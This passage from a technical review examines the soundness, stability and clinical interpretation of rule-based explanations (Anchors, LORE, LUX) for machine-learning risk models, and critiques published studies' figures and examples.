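None of these datasets is clinical, and the failure rates range from 3.0% to 99.7% for the same explainer and type of model, so they give little basis for predicting the rate for a hospital's risk classifier. The check took less than 0.2 seconds per explanation on four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds on German credit. But the solver needs the model's trees, which a hospital that bought its model from a vendor may not have. Ignatiev and colleagues also recommend the method only for small and medium-sized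 models.

### How many exceptions does a rule have?

A solver that looks for a single counterexample does not distinguish a rule with one exception from one that is wrong half the time. A two-condition rule for German credit leaves 19 features free. Even if each had only two possible values, 524,288 inputs would meet the rule's conditions, and one exception would make the rule optimistic. A failure rate of 99.7% is therefore possible even if the rules are nearly always right.

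Model counting computes, exactly or approximately, how many of the inputs that satisfy a rule get a different label from the one the rule predicts. On the invented ward, the model flags patients who have raised lactate and are either 65 or over or breathing fast. The rule "raised lactate and diabetes" therefore fails for one in four of the possible inputs that satisfy it.

In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) cites a companion study that applied model counting to rule explanations. He reports that the chance of a wrong prediction was "significant" but gives no figure.

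Counting a rule's exceptions with equal weight on every possible input can still mislead, because patients are not spread evenly over those inputs. In the ward's records, the rule "raised lactate and diabetes" fails for only one patient in 20. The share of exceptions among real patients is usually more relevant to a hospital.

*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* took the rules that Anchors gave for a random forest's predictions and tested them on people whose records were not used to train the forest. On average, the forest gave the label that the rule was meant to explain to 92% of the people who satisfied the rule on COMPAS, 95% on a dataset about employees leaving their jobs, and 96% on a US national health survey.

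Both studies used COMPAS. Ignatiev and colleagues found counterexamples to 84.4% of the rules for that dataset, while in the other study only 8% of real people who satisfied a rule got a different label. The two studies used different models and may have prepared the data differently, so we can't combine the figures exactly. Still, they suggest that most rules have exceptions but hold for most people who satisfy them.

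However, some rules can be poor even when average agreement is high. Ten rules with an average agreement of 92% might include nine at 96% and one at 56%. A clinician shown the 56% rule could not tell from the average that it was poor.

### Rules that contradict each other

A solver can also compare rules with one another, which doesn't require access to the model. On the invented ward, consider these two rules:

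- raised lactate and diabetes, therefore high risk
- under 65 and breathing normally, therefore low risk

A 50-year-old with diabetes, raised lactate and normal breathing satisfies both rules. When one patient could satisfy two rules for different labels, the rules have negative overlap, and at least one of them must have an exception. Here it is the high-risk rule, because the model doesn't flag this patient.

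Siala and colleagues tested whether anchors had negative overlap, a question that Ribeiro and colleagues had left open when they introduced the method. They repeated the original experiments on the income, loan and rearrest data with four types of model, and generated a rule for every person in the validation sets. For each pair of rules with different labels, they used a solver to check whether one person could satisfy both. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which this was possible.

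| Model | Rearrest | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |

Each rule belongs to many pairs, so even these small percentages can mean many conflicts per rule. For boosted trees on the income data, Anchors produced 565 different rules and 3,195 conflicting pairs, so the average rule conflicted with about 11 others. For the same type of model on the rearrest data, it produced 333 rules and 87 conflicting pairs, or about 0.5 conflicts per rule.

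Siala and colleagues observe that the most accurate models tend to have the least negative overlap, and suggest that anchor quality depends on model quality. The loan data fit this less well. Logistic regression had the most overlap, at 9.38%, but its accuracy on unseen loans (83.5%) was almost the same as the random forest's (83.6%).

Rules that rarely conflict can still be unsound. Ignatiev and colleagues found counterexamples to 99.4% of anchors for boosted trees on the rearrest data, where Siala and colleagues found one of the lowest rates of overlap. Overlap is probably low because two long rules often require incompatible values of some feature, such as age, so nobody can satisfy both, however many exceptions each rule has.

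Some of the conflicts may also involve people who could not exist, because Siala and colleagues gave the solver only basic facts about numbers, such as that a length of 17 cannot also be above 30. Their method accepts further constraints if someone supplies them.

### Tests with a known answer

Solvers check whether a rule guarantees a label. Known-answer tests check more directly whether an explainer finds the right features. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* includes a test that shows why this matters. Its data have 100 features and a numerical outcome *Y*:

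*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ if *X*₅ ≤ 0

*Y* = *X*₃ + *X*₄ if *X*₅ > 0

Only three features matter for any one case, and the sign of *X*₅ determines which three. The paper scores each explainer on the share of relevant features it finds and the share of its chosen features that are irrelevant. It also measures the error in predicting the outcome from the chosen features alone.

| Method | Relevant features found | Chosen features that are irrelevant | Prediction error |
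|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 99% | 2% | 0.02 |
| INVASE, which selects features with neural networks | 99% | 87% | 0.006 |
| SHAP | 73% | 27% | 0.79 |
| LIME | 50% | 49% | 5.01 |

INVASE had the lowest prediction error even though 87% of the features it selected were noise. A score based on prediction barely penalises irrelevant features, and precision has the same weakness as a measure of rules.

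This table omits Anchors because Anchors explains only labels, not numerical outcomes. The known-answer test of Anchors described at the start of this report comes from the paper's appendix. Anchors' rules there were much longer than those of the paper's own method, but length alone doesn't show which conditions were irrelevant.

The health survey shows a similar pattern on real data. Of the 991 anchors whose lengths the paper lists, 704 had a single condition, but 68 had five or more, and the longest had 16 in a dataset with 17 features. Only 16 of the 997 rules from the paper's method had five or more conditions, and none had more than seven. Agreement with the forest was 96% for Anchors and 97% for the paper's method, so the longer anchors brought no overall gain. The comparison somewhat favours the paper's method because it builds its rules from a random forest, and the model being explained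 was also a random forest.

### What mathematics shows about Anchors for text

With generated data, we know what determines the outcome but have to assume that the model learned it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, avoid this assumption by analysing text classifiers whose formulas are simple enough to show which words matter. They study an idealised version of Anchors that uses the exact precision of every possible set of words. It returns the shortest set that meets the precision threshold, choosing the most precise if several are equally short.

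They prove that this version never includes a word that the model ignores. To measure precision, Anchors keeps the words in the rule and independently replaces each other word with a placeholder half the time. If the model ignores a word, dropping it from the rule leaves the precision unchanged. The shorter rule would then pass too, so a rule containing that word can't be the shortest one that passes.

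The actual software doesn't have this guarantee, because it estimates precision from samples and doesn't try every rule. The proof also doesn't carry over to patient records. For tables, Anchors copies the values of a rule's features from real rows, so dropping a condition that the model ignores can change the values of the other features. In the earlier example about coarse bins, this is how low blood pressure entered a rule for a model that used only lactate. Lopardo and colleagues leave tabular data to future work.

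Even the idealised version can omit a word that matters. Suppose a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs *m* times and the rule doesn't include it, the chance that every copy disappears is (1/2)^*m*, so

precision("good") = 1 − (1/2)^*m*

With four copies, the precision of "good" alone is 93.75%, which is below the 95% threshold, so Anchors returns both words. With five copies, it is 96.9%, so "good" meets the threshold alone. Lopardo and colleagues ran the software 100 times on each version of the review, and "very" usually dropped out of the rule once the fifth copy was added.

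Clinical notes often repeat words. If a model flagged only notes that contained both "sepsis" and "hypotension", and one note mentioned sepsis five times, Anchors could explain the flag with "hypotension" alone, omitting the word repeated most in the note.

The results are more favourable for linear models, which add up a weight for each word in a document. Lopardo and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the idealised version includes only words that push towards the predicted label, and adds those with the strongest influence first.

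They also compared the software's rules with the model's most influential words on three sets of reviews, using a score that is 1 when the two lists are identical. For logistic regression, the average was 0.69 on restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.32 on film reviews. A score of 0.32 means the lists share about half their words. When the model gave a probability below 75%, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. Results for neural networks were broadly similar.

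Lopardo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to confident predictions, where many short rules pass and the software picks one more or less at random. If the same happens with clinical models, explanations for patients far above the cutoff may be the least informative about what raised their risk.

### Does one counterexample refute a rule?

Marques-Silva, who co-wrote both solver studies, argues that model-agnostic explainers such as Anchors can mislead people by leaving out critical features. He points out that Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule for which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". If that were literally true, no anchor would have a counterexample. He concludes that these explanations are insufficient in the vast majority of cases. This holds for four of the five datasets, but with the loan data included, about 64% of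 all explanations are insufficient.

The formal definition of Anchors requires only high precision on a chosen sampling distribution. A rule with 95% precision can be wrong for one in 20 sampled cases, so a single counterexample doesn't violate the definition. To show that Anchors fails by its own standard, we would have to measure precision on that distribution and find that too many rules fall below the threshold, which the solver studies did not do.

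The counterargument is that people read the rule, not the definition that allows exceptions. A clinician could reasonably take "Raised lactate and diabetes, therefore high risk" as a guarantee, because it doesn't include the word "usually". If 400 patients a year satisfied a rule with 95% precision, the model would give 20 of them the other label. The solver studies did not test how people read rules, so this argument needs support from experiments with users.

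Another objection is that some counterexamples could never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges that the results for boosted trees were computed as if every input were possible, which for census data could include a husband who has never married. He says that later work that accounted for inferred background knowledge found less negative results on average, but he still doubts that these explainers can make AI trustworthy.

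Constraints can exclude impossible inputs. A clinician could safely add the constraint that no outpatient is on a ventilator, but constraints inferred from records are riskier. In the earlier example, every patient on the ward had either both raised lactate and diabetes or neither, so a program might infer that the two always occur together. The solver would then exclude diabetic patients with normal lactate, who are common elsewhere and would reveal which of the two features the model uses.

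A solver can list many counterexamples to a rule, so clinicians could also judge whether such patients exist. The counterexample to "raised lactate and diabetes" is a diabetic patient under 65 with raised lactate and normal breathing, and any hospital might admit such a patient.

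## How much do the rules change between similar patients?

A rule can hold for nearly everyone who satisfies it and still be only one of many the explainer could have given. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) reran Anchors on unchanged records from COMPAS, a reoffending dataset, and got an average of seven different rules per person. A clinician would normally see only one rule per patient. Rules also change when a patient's values change slightly, but most published measurements don't separate changes caused by the model from changes caused by the explainer.

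### Why a rule changes

When two nearly identical patients get the same label from the model but different rules from the explainer, the model may really be treating them differently. The rules can also differ because of random sampling, a value that crosses the edge of a bin, or a choice between equally valid rules, and in those cases the difference is not information about the model.

Explainers estimate a rule's precision from randomly drawn cases, so a borderline rule can pass on one run and fail on the next. If a rule's true precision is exactly 95% and an explainer requires at least 95% on a sample of 100 cases, the rule will pass on about 62% of runs. On the other runs, the explainer adds a condition. Explainers that fit a tree to artificial neighbours, such as LORE, have a similar problem because they draw the neighbours at random. Bobek and Nalepa developed another explainer of this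 kind, LUX. Their paper, *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), shows five explanations from consecutive runs on the same case and data, and they differ.

Bin edges can separate patients who get the same prediction from the model. Suppose a model flags everyone with a lactate above 2.0, and the explainer's bins have edges at 1.6 and 2.4. For a patient at 2.41, "lactate above 2.4" is a sufficient rule. A patient at 2.39 doesn't satisfy it, and the narrowest range available for her is 1.6 to 2.4. That range includes people whom the model doesn't flag, so the explainer may add a condition that the model doesn't use, as in the earlier example of coarse bins.

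A patient can also have several valid rules with very little in common. In artificial lung-cancer data with 11 yes-or-no features, Amoukou and Brunel found five sets of features for one person, each of which preserved the label with a probability of at least 90%. One set was smoking and fatigue, and another was coughing and allergy. An explainer could switch between these two sets, which share no features, without any change in the model or the person.

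A change of rule between similar patients can correctly reflect a real change in the model's behaviour. In the invented ward, the model flags patients who have raised lactate and are either breathing fast or aged 65 or over. A 66-year-old with raised lactate and fast breathing might get the rule "raised lactate and 65 or over". A 64-year-old who is otherwise identical can't get that rule, so hers will be "raised lactate and fast breathing". If their breathing became normal, the model would still flag the older patient but not the younger one.

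Perfect stability is therefore the wrong goal. An explainer that printed "raised lactate" for every flagged patient would be perfectly stable, but it would always leave out something the model requires.

These causes often act together. When several rules are equally valid, a random draw or a tiny change in the patient's values determines which one the explainer prints.

### Two measures of change

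The simplest measure is the number of distinct rules an explainer gives over repeated runs, or over slightly altered copies of one patient. This count doesn't show how often each rule appears. Suppose 50 copies of a patient produce ten distinct rules. One rule might appear 41 times and the other nine once each, or each of the ten might appear five times. Two copies picked at random would have the same rule 67% of the time in the first case and 8% of the time in the second.

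The other common measure, Jaccard dissimilarity, compares the features in two rules. We divide the number of features the rules share by the number that appear in either rule, as Kozielski and colleagues did for their overlap score, and subtract the result from one. The dissimilarity is 0 when the rules use the same features and 1 when they share none. "Raised lactate and 65 or over" and "raised lactate and fast breathing" share one feature out of three, so their dissimilarity is 0.67.

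This measure ignores thresholds. "Age under 50" and "age over 60" count as a perfect match because both use age. It also penalises changes to short rules more heavily. Replacing one of two features gives 0.67, while replacing one of ten gives 0.18.

### Anchors on four healthcare datasets

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measured the stability of Anchors on four public healthcare datasets, which cover Caesarean sections (26,284 records from national health surveys), the eye disease diabetic retinopathy (1,151 records), breast cancer diagnosis (569) and early-stage diabetes (520). They trained a random forest of 100 trees on each dataset and used Anchors to explain its predictions for the test records at three precision thresholds. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every feature, ran Anchors again, and compared the two rules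 for each patient.

| Dataset | Precision threshold | Average precision | Average coverage | Average number of conditions | Average dissimilarity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 90% | 96% | 29% | 2.35 | 0.39 |
| Caesarean section | 95% | 97% | 24% | 2.81 | 0.40 |
| Caesarean section | 99% | 99% | 19% | 3.65 | 0.47 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90% | 91% | 2% | 11.01 | 0.54 |
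| Diabetic retinopathy | 95% | 94% | 1% | 13.89 | 0.56 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 99% | 96% | 1% | 16.89 | 0.56 |
| Breast cancer | 90% | 99% | 22% | 2.03 | 0.72 |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 99% | 22% | 2.05 | 0.72 |
| Breast cancer | 99% | 100% | 18% | 2.37 | 0.70 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 90% | 93% | 36% | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 95% | 99% | 21% | 3.22 | 0.45 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 99% | 100% | 19% | 3.60 | 0.47 |

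The retinopathy rules would be of little use to a clinician. Even at the lowest threshold, they averaged 11 conditions and covered 2% of cases, or about 23 people in a dataset of that size. At the 99% threshold, they averaged nearly 17 conditions. The standard deviation of their length was 10.79, so some rules must have had at least 24 conditions, although the dataset has only 19 columns. Presumably these rules set both a lower and an upper limit on some measurements.

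The retinopathy results don't support Qureshi and colleagues' conclusion that Anchors reliably reaches the required precision. Average precision was 94% with a threshold of 95%, and 96% with a threshold of 99%, so many rules must have fallen below the threshold. This may be partly because the random forest was right about only 68% of the retinopathy test cases, compared with 97% to 99% on the other datasets, and a poor model may have an erratic decision boundary that no short rule can follow. Siala and colleagues similarly suggest that the quality of anchors depends on the quality of the model.

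The breast cancer rules changed the most, even though they look much better, with about two conditions, 22% coverage and 99% precision. If both of a patient's rules have two features, their dissimilarity can only be 0, 0.67 or 1. At the 90% threshold, the average of 0.72 and standard deviation of 0.18 imply that roughly three-quarters of patients had one of their two features replaced, about a fifth had both replaced, and only about 3% kept both. These estimates assume that every rule has exactly two features, which is nearly true at that threshold.

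The most likely reason is that many of the 30 breast cancer measurements can substitute for one another. For example, the area and perimeter of a cell nucleus are bound to rise and fall together. Anchors would then have many equally precise pairs to choose from, so a change from one pair to another would reveal little about the model.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that longer rules are more sensitive to noise. In the Caesarean and early diabetes data, stricter thresholds did lead to both longer rules and more change. The pattern does not hold across datasets, since the breast cancer rules were the shortest and least stable. The amount of change also varied a lot between patients. In the Caesarean data at the 90% threshold, the standard deviation of the dissimilarity was 0.41, close to the maximum possible for an average of 0.39. The rules for many patients must therefore have kept nearly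 the same features, while those for many others changed almost entirely.

The study also gives stability scores of 0.042 to 0.067 for LIME and 0.0002 to 0.013 for SHAP. We can't compare these with the scores for Anchors, even though they look far better, because they measure the total change in numerical weights, while the Anchors scores measure the dissimilarity between sets of features.

### What the noise did

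Noise of 0.01 amounts to less than four days in a patient's age, but it can change whether a patient meets a condition on a feature that can only be 0 or 1. The rules that Qureshi and colleagues print for the early diabetes data contain such conditions, including "polyuria ≤ 0" and "itching > 0" (polyuria is passing too much urine). A patient without polyuria has a value of exactly 0, and random noise makes that value positive half the time. Anchors then counts her as meeting the condition "polyuria > 0", just like a patient who has the symptom.

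This change probably wouldn't affect the random forest's prediction, because its trees normally split a yes-or-no feature halfway between 0 and 1. The explainer would therefore describe the patient as having a symptom that she lacks and that the model still treats as absent. If a patient lacks ten symptoms, the chance that noise leaves all ten on the correct side of the cut is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

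This flaw can't account for all of the instability. Most features in the early diabetes data are symptoms coded as 0 or 1, yet the rules for that data changed less than those for breast cancer, where the features are measurements. Even among measurements, a fixed amount of noise barely affects an area in the hundreds but could matter for a ratio that varies by a few hundredths. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their noise ignores categories and physiological ranges, and they describe the results as a numerical stress test, not as evidence about realistic changes in patients.

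A more serious problem affects their printed example. They present two rules from the early diabetes data as explanations of the same patient:

- without noise: age at most 47.5, no polyuria, no blurred vision, gender coded as 1, and itching
- with noise: polydipsia (excessive thirst), irritability, no obesity, and age over 58

A patient must satisfy the rule that explains her classification. For both rules to apply, the noise would have had to add more than ten years to her age, which is over 1,000 times the noise's standard deviation. The two rules may belong to different patients, or the code that added the noise may have had an error. Either way, the example isn't evidence that a small change in a patient can produce a very different rule. If the same mistake affected the main experiment, the dissimilarity figures in the table could be too high.

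The example also shows the weakness of counting features. The rules share one feature out of eight, which gives a dissimilarity of 0.88, but that feature is age, and their conditions on age contradict each other. The paper is unclear about whether its calculation compares features or whole conditions. Comparing whole conditions would give a dissimilarity of 1.

Qureshi and colleagues fixed their random seeds but don't report results without noise, so we can't tell how much of the change the noise caused. On the invented ward, an explainer that chose at random between the two tied rules would give a flagged patient different rules in half of all pairs of runs. Even with no noise, the average dissimilarity would be 0.33, as high as the lowest figure in the table.

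### Repeated runs with nothing changed

Amoukou and Brunel used random forests trained on COMPAS, NHANES I (the US national health survey) and Attrition (data on employees leaving their jobs). They took 100 random people from each test set and made 50 noisy copies of each, with changes they describe as too small to alter the prediction. They then counted how many different rules each person received.

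| Dataset | Anchors: average number of distinct rules | Amoukou and Brunel's method: average number of distinct rules | "std" printed for Anchors | Largest standard deviation possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 10 | 1.5 | 76 | about 19 |
| NHANES I | 6.83 | 1.1 | 139 | about 16 |
| Attrition | 14 | 1.13 | 58 | about 22 |

On COMPAS, Anchors gave an average of seven distinct rules across copies without noise and ten across copies with noise. Most of the variety on that dataset therefore seems to come from randomness in Anchors itself. The two averages don't give the exact share, because a noisy copy can also receive a rule that would have appeared without noise. The noise-free average for NHANES I, the only health dataset of the three, would be useful here.

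The numbers printed as standard deviations are almost certainly variances. Counts that run from 1 to about 50 and average 10 can't have a standard deviation of 76. The same paper also prints 3.91 under "std" for the lengths of the NHANES I rules, but the lengths it lists have a variance of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Taking square roots gives standard deviations of about 8.7 for COMPAS, 11.8 for NHANES I and 7.6 for Attrition.

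With that correction, the problem seems very uneven in NHANES I. An average of 6.83 with a standard deviation of 11.8 means that most people got only a few rules while a minority probably got dozens. Attrition may be uneven in another way. Anchors' rules there averaged only 0.82 conditions, so at least 18% of them must have had none, yet the average person received 14 distinct rules.

The noise in this study, like that of Qureshi and colleagues, is flawed because it ignores the difference between categories and measurements. It was also much larger than theirs. Amoukou and Brunel write it as a normal distribution with variance 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. Noise of that size would push a feature with the value 0 above 0.5, where a tree would normally split it, about 6% of the time.

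Their own method was much more stable, with between 1.1 and 1.5 rules per person. Part of this advantage comes from the method's design. It takes its rules from the regions into which a fitted random forest divides the data and doesn't sample new cases for each explanation, so small changes to a patient's features within a region leave the rule unchanged. It also looks for all the sufficient sets of features, whereas Anchors returns only one rule. In the lung-cancer example, the method can report that coughing appears in four of the five sets, which is more informative than any one of them.

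Stable rules aren't necessarily faithful, but the appendix has some evidence of faithfulness from a test in which the label is known to depend on three of the 102 features. The method found all the relevant features, and only 3% of the features it chose were irrelevant. Anchors found 80% of the relevant features, and 48% of the features it chose were irrelevant.

Irrelevant conditions can make rules unstable. In the same test, Amoukou and Brunel compared the Anchors rules for two neighbouring cases. Each rule had five conditions, and the two rules shared two features, both relevant. Six other features appeared in only one of the rules, and five of those were noise. The test had 99 noise features, so an explainer that adds irrelevant conditions is unlikely to pick the same ones twice. A condition that appears in only some runs is therefore suspect, although relevant conditions can also vary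 when several rules are valid.

The two cases had to be close on only two of the 102 features to count as neighbours. Some of the noise conditions may therefore have differed because the cases had different values for the features in those conditions. But the paper also reports that Anchors was very sensitive to the random seed in this test, so different values probably don't fully explain why the conditions differed.

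### Neighbours with contradictory rules

Neighbours on opposite sides of the model's boundary should get different rules because they have different labels, but no one should satisfy both rules. The solver-based study of negative overlap searches for any possible person who satisfies two such rules. Bobek and Mozolewski measure how much the rules conflict only on real records close to the patient.

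They start with the patient's *k* nearest neighbours in the data and compare her rule with the rule of each neighbour who has a different label. For each pair of rules,

overlap = (neighbours who satisfy both rules) / (neighbours who satisfy at least one)

If the overlap is at least 1%, the two rules count as contradictory, and the pair adds

overlap × (0.5 + 0.3 × *s* + 0.2 × *c*)

to the patient's total. Here *s* is how far the rules use the same features, and *c* is a term that depends on how confident the rules are. Dividing the total by *k* gives her disagreement score.

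Suppose *k* is 10. The patient's rule covers six of the ten neighbours, one opposing rule covers four, and two neighbours satisfy both rules. The overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. If *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 0, the pair adds 0.1625. If no other rule contradicts hers, the patient's score is about 0.016. Scores can be this low despite a clear conflict because neighbours with the same label add nothing.

Bobek and Mozolewski applied the score to rules from LUX on six standard datasets, two of them medical (breast cancer and Pima, which concerns diabetes). They varied *k* from 5 to 100, together with a setting that controls how locally LUX works, for 1,350 configurations in all. The average score was 0.025. Breast cancer had the lowest, at 0.007, although it was also the dataset on which Anchors' rules changed most after noise. The two results come from different explainers, but they are compatible in principle,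 because a patient's rule can change constantly without contradicting a neighbour's if many interchangeable rules give her the same label.

They also tried to reduce the conflicts by adding a condition to the broader of two contradictory rules. Their method looks at the neighbours who satisfy both rules and finds the single cut on one feature that best separates the conflicting predictions. It adds this cut only if the patient still satisfies the narrowed rule. The disagreement score fell by 10.58% on average, including 13.0% on breast cancer and 11.3% on Pima.

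Narrowing a rule can raise the score, although the paper argues that it never can because a narrower rule covers fewer people. The overlap is a ratio, so it can rise even as coverage falls. Suppose one rule covers 20 neighbours, including all five whom an opposing rule covers, so that the overlap is 5/20, or 25%. If a new condition removes ten of the 20 but only one of the shared five, the overlap rises to 4/11, or 36%. The average score still fell on all six datasets, so the method helped in practice.

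Bobek and Mozolewski also report that narrowing the rules barely changed their "fidelity", which rose by 0.12% on average. They calculate fidelity by comparing the rules' predictions with the true labels in the data, not with the model's predictions. If a model wrongly flags a patient who never deteriorates, a rule that correctly reproduces the flag lowers this score. The narrower rules therefore predict outcomes about as well as the original ones, but we can't tell from this result whether they describe the model any better.

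The distinction matters more in their last experiment, on a classifier that recognises the working state of a coal-cutting machine. They added rules written by experts and let the method narrow the explainer's rules but not the experts'. The disagreement score fell by 69%, and agreement with the true states rose by 15%. In a hospital, the same procedure could use clinical guidelines as the protected rules. Explanations would then conflict with the guidelines less often, even for patients where the model itself departs from the guidelines, whom a clinician would have particular reason to want to know about.

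### Differences between real patients

None of these experiments changed patient data in ways a clinician would recognise as small. Realistic differences include a second lactate result from an hour later, a breathing rate counted by another nurse, or a one-year increase in age. These differences are larger than 0.01 for some features and zero for most yes-or-no features. Features also tend to change together. For example, a patient whose circulation is failing may have a higher lactate and a lower blood pressure at the next reading. Qureshi and colleagues suggest future work using noise that respects categories and the normal range of each measurement.

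An earlier comparison, *Interpretability in healthcare* (ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2021), tested Anchors and LORE alongside LIME, SHAP and two other explainers on several kinds of real healthcare data. One of its measures was identity, which usually means that an explainer gives the same explanation when it is given the same case again. MAPLE scored highest on identity on every dataset and LIME scored lowest, so Anchors and LORE came between them. This ranking doesn't show how often a patient's rule would change.

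A more informative experiment would first run the explainer many times on each unchanged record to measure how much its rules vary by chance. It would then make realistic changes to the records and keep only those to which the model still gives the same label and nearly the same probability. Any additional variation would come from bin edges, a switch between valid rules or the model itself, and a few more queries could help to distinguish these causes. For the 66-year-old and the 64-year-old on the invented ward, one would change each patient's breathing to normal. The label changes only for the younger patient, so the model does treat the two differently. If the explainer had instead switched rules at a lactate of 2.4 in the model that flags everyone above 2.0, setting each patient's lactate to values on both sides of 2.4 would leave both labels unchanged, which would show that the edge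 came from the explainer's bins and not the model.

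## Which wrong conclusions can a rule lead a clinician to draw?

Even a stable and faithful rule describes only the model, but clinicians have to make decisions about patients. One who reads "raised lactate and age 65 or over, therefore high risk" might conclude that the patient will probably deteriorate, that lowering her lactate would make her safer, that her other results don't matter, or that the next patient like her is in the same danger. None of these conclusions follows from the rule, even if its precision is 100%.

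### Precision and the outcome

Suppose 200 patients satisfy a rule for "high risk" and the model flags 190 of them, which gives a precision of 95%. If 30% of those flagged patients go on to have the event, that is 57 people. The other 133 flagged patients don't have it, and the model never flagged the remaining ten. In general,

P( flagged and has the event | satisfies the rule ) = precision × P( has the event | flagged and satisfies the rule )

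which here is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%. A clinician who took the 95% as this patient's chance of the event would overestimate it about threefold, because the right figure for a flagged patient who satisfies the rule is 30%.

A 30% event rate in a group that a model flags as "high risk" doesn't make it a bad model. If the cutoff for "high risk" is 20%, the developers may have intended the model to flag that group.

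Some rules in the same format do describe patient outcomes. *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results* explains one model's predictions of asthma-related hospital visits using rules from a second model. One rule is that a patient who filled at least 89 asthma relievers in the past year will have at least one such visit in the next year. A high score for that rule would be evidence about patients, but not about how the first model made its prediction. A clinician who uses both kinds of tool can't tell from a rule's wording whether its percentage is evidence about patients or about the model.

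### An ovarian cancer rule with 100% precision

Ucuzal and Kıvrak (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer*, trained models to distinguish malignant from benign ovarian masses using blood tests and basic details from 309 patients, 140 of whom had cancer. Their best model was right 89% of the time. They suggest that anchors with 100% precision and about 2.5% coverage can support "rule-in" decisions for some groups of patients. But the example they print, for patient 127, predicts "benign" when four conditions hold: globulin is at most 29.9, alpha-fetoprotein (AFP) is at most 1.63, alkaline phosphatase is at most 71, and sodium is between 140.5 and 142.4.

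Coverage of 2.5% is about eight of the 309 patients. The paper gives no count, and no whole number of patients out of 309 rounds to 2.5%, so the software presumably calculated coverage on a different set of cases. Eight patients are weak evidence in any case. Even if all eight had benign masses, a standard 95% lower confidence bound on the true share of benign masses among such patients would be only 69%.

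The 100% refers to the model's predictions, not the diagnoses, so it doesn't mean that all eight were benign, either. Ucuzal and Kıvrak define an anchor by whether the prediction stays the same when other features change. In their count of the model's errors, 25 of the 186 masses it called benign, or 13%, were malignant. (The count labels the two classes inconsistently, but the totals of 140 and 169 show which is which.) If the eight patients were typical of those 186, about one of them would have cancer and the rule's precision would still be 100%.

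"Rule-in" is also an odd description of this example, because ruling in a disease normally means concluding that the patient has it. A clinician who acted on this rule would be ruling cancer out, and a mistake could delay treatment.

### What the rule leaves out

Patient 127 was 66 years old, with an HE4 of 531.8 and a CA125 of 260.3. Both are blood markers that doctors use to assess suspected ovarian cancer. According to Ucuzal and Kıvrak, the model's predicted risk jumps at an HE4 of about 70 and rises sharply once CA125 exceeds 35. This patient's values were more than seven times those levels, but the rule includes neither marker.

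In the SHAP weights for the same patient, HE4 pushed the prediction towards "malignant" by 2.05, the second-largest weight of any feature, but low AFP pushed it towards "benign" by 2.51. The rule omits HE4 because its four conditions were enough to produce "benign" in the cases that Anchors sampled. A clinician who saw only the rule could easily assume that the tumour markers were unremarkable. The paper describes the prediction as malignant in one passage and benign in two others, so it is hard to say whether the model was right.

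A feature can be missing from a rule because it favoured the opposite label but was outweighed, because another feature made it redundant, or because it changed the patient's probability but not her label, as fast breathing did on the invented ward. Alibi's guide encourages readers to treat missing features as irrelevant by repeating the claim that changes to the other features "do not matter", which is true at most for the label.

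### Acting on a named condition

A rule lists conditions that are enough for a label, but removing one of them may not change the label. Our patient on the invented ward is over 65 and has raised lactate and fast breathing, so "raised lactate and fast breathing" is a faithful rule for her. If her breathing slowed to normal, the model would still flag her because of her age.

For a 50-year-old with the same two signs, normal breathing would change the label but might not make her any safer. A sedative could lower her predicted risk by slowing her breathing and still make her worse, because fast breathing is often how the body gets rid of excess acid.

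Clinicians could draw similar wrong conclusions from real models. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built a readable model of hospital readmission that adds up a separate score for each feature and for some pairs of features. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest scores all came from drugs, mostly for chemotherapy and its side effects. Setting those six scores to zero would cut the predicted risk to about 73%. Nobody would stop a cancer patient's anti-nausea drug to lower the risk, because the drugs are obviously a sign of serious illness. It would be easier to mistake a less familiar feature for a cause. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model "is not causal" and leave it to human experts to work out the causes.

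Explanations that suggest changes make it easier to assume that changing a feature would change the patient's outcome. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) gives an example from data on survival after breast cancer surgery, in which the patient has nine lymph nodes containing cancer. One suggested change lowers the number to four, and a more reliable one lowers it to two. "Reliable" here means that the model's rules would still give the new prediction if their thresholds shifted slightly. But the number measures how far the cancer had spread by the time of surgery, so no treatment can change it.

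Umbrico and colleagues, who turned the rules of a lymphedema model into a ranking of factors, describe their method as inferring "causal correlations". The method scores a factor mainly by how many of the rules that apply to a patient contain it. A factor that appears in all of them gets the top score, even if it is redundant in every one. For one patient profile with a predicted risk of 27%, a body mass index of 32.5 received a weight of 85%. Umbrico and colleagues say that personalised predictions can support lifestyle advice, and a clinician might well respond to that figure by recommending weight loss. This may be good advice, but the number of rules that contain body mass index is not evidence for it.

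*Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results* gives better suggestions with its asthma rules. It treats one patient's 89 relievers as a sign of poorly controlled asthma, and recommends adjusting the prescribed medication, encouraging the patient to take it as directed, and avoiding triggers. Prescribing fewer relievers would lower the count, and probably the predicted risk, but it could leave the patient without relief during an attack. The rule still doesn't show that the recommended treatment works, because that requires evidence from trials.

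### The next patient

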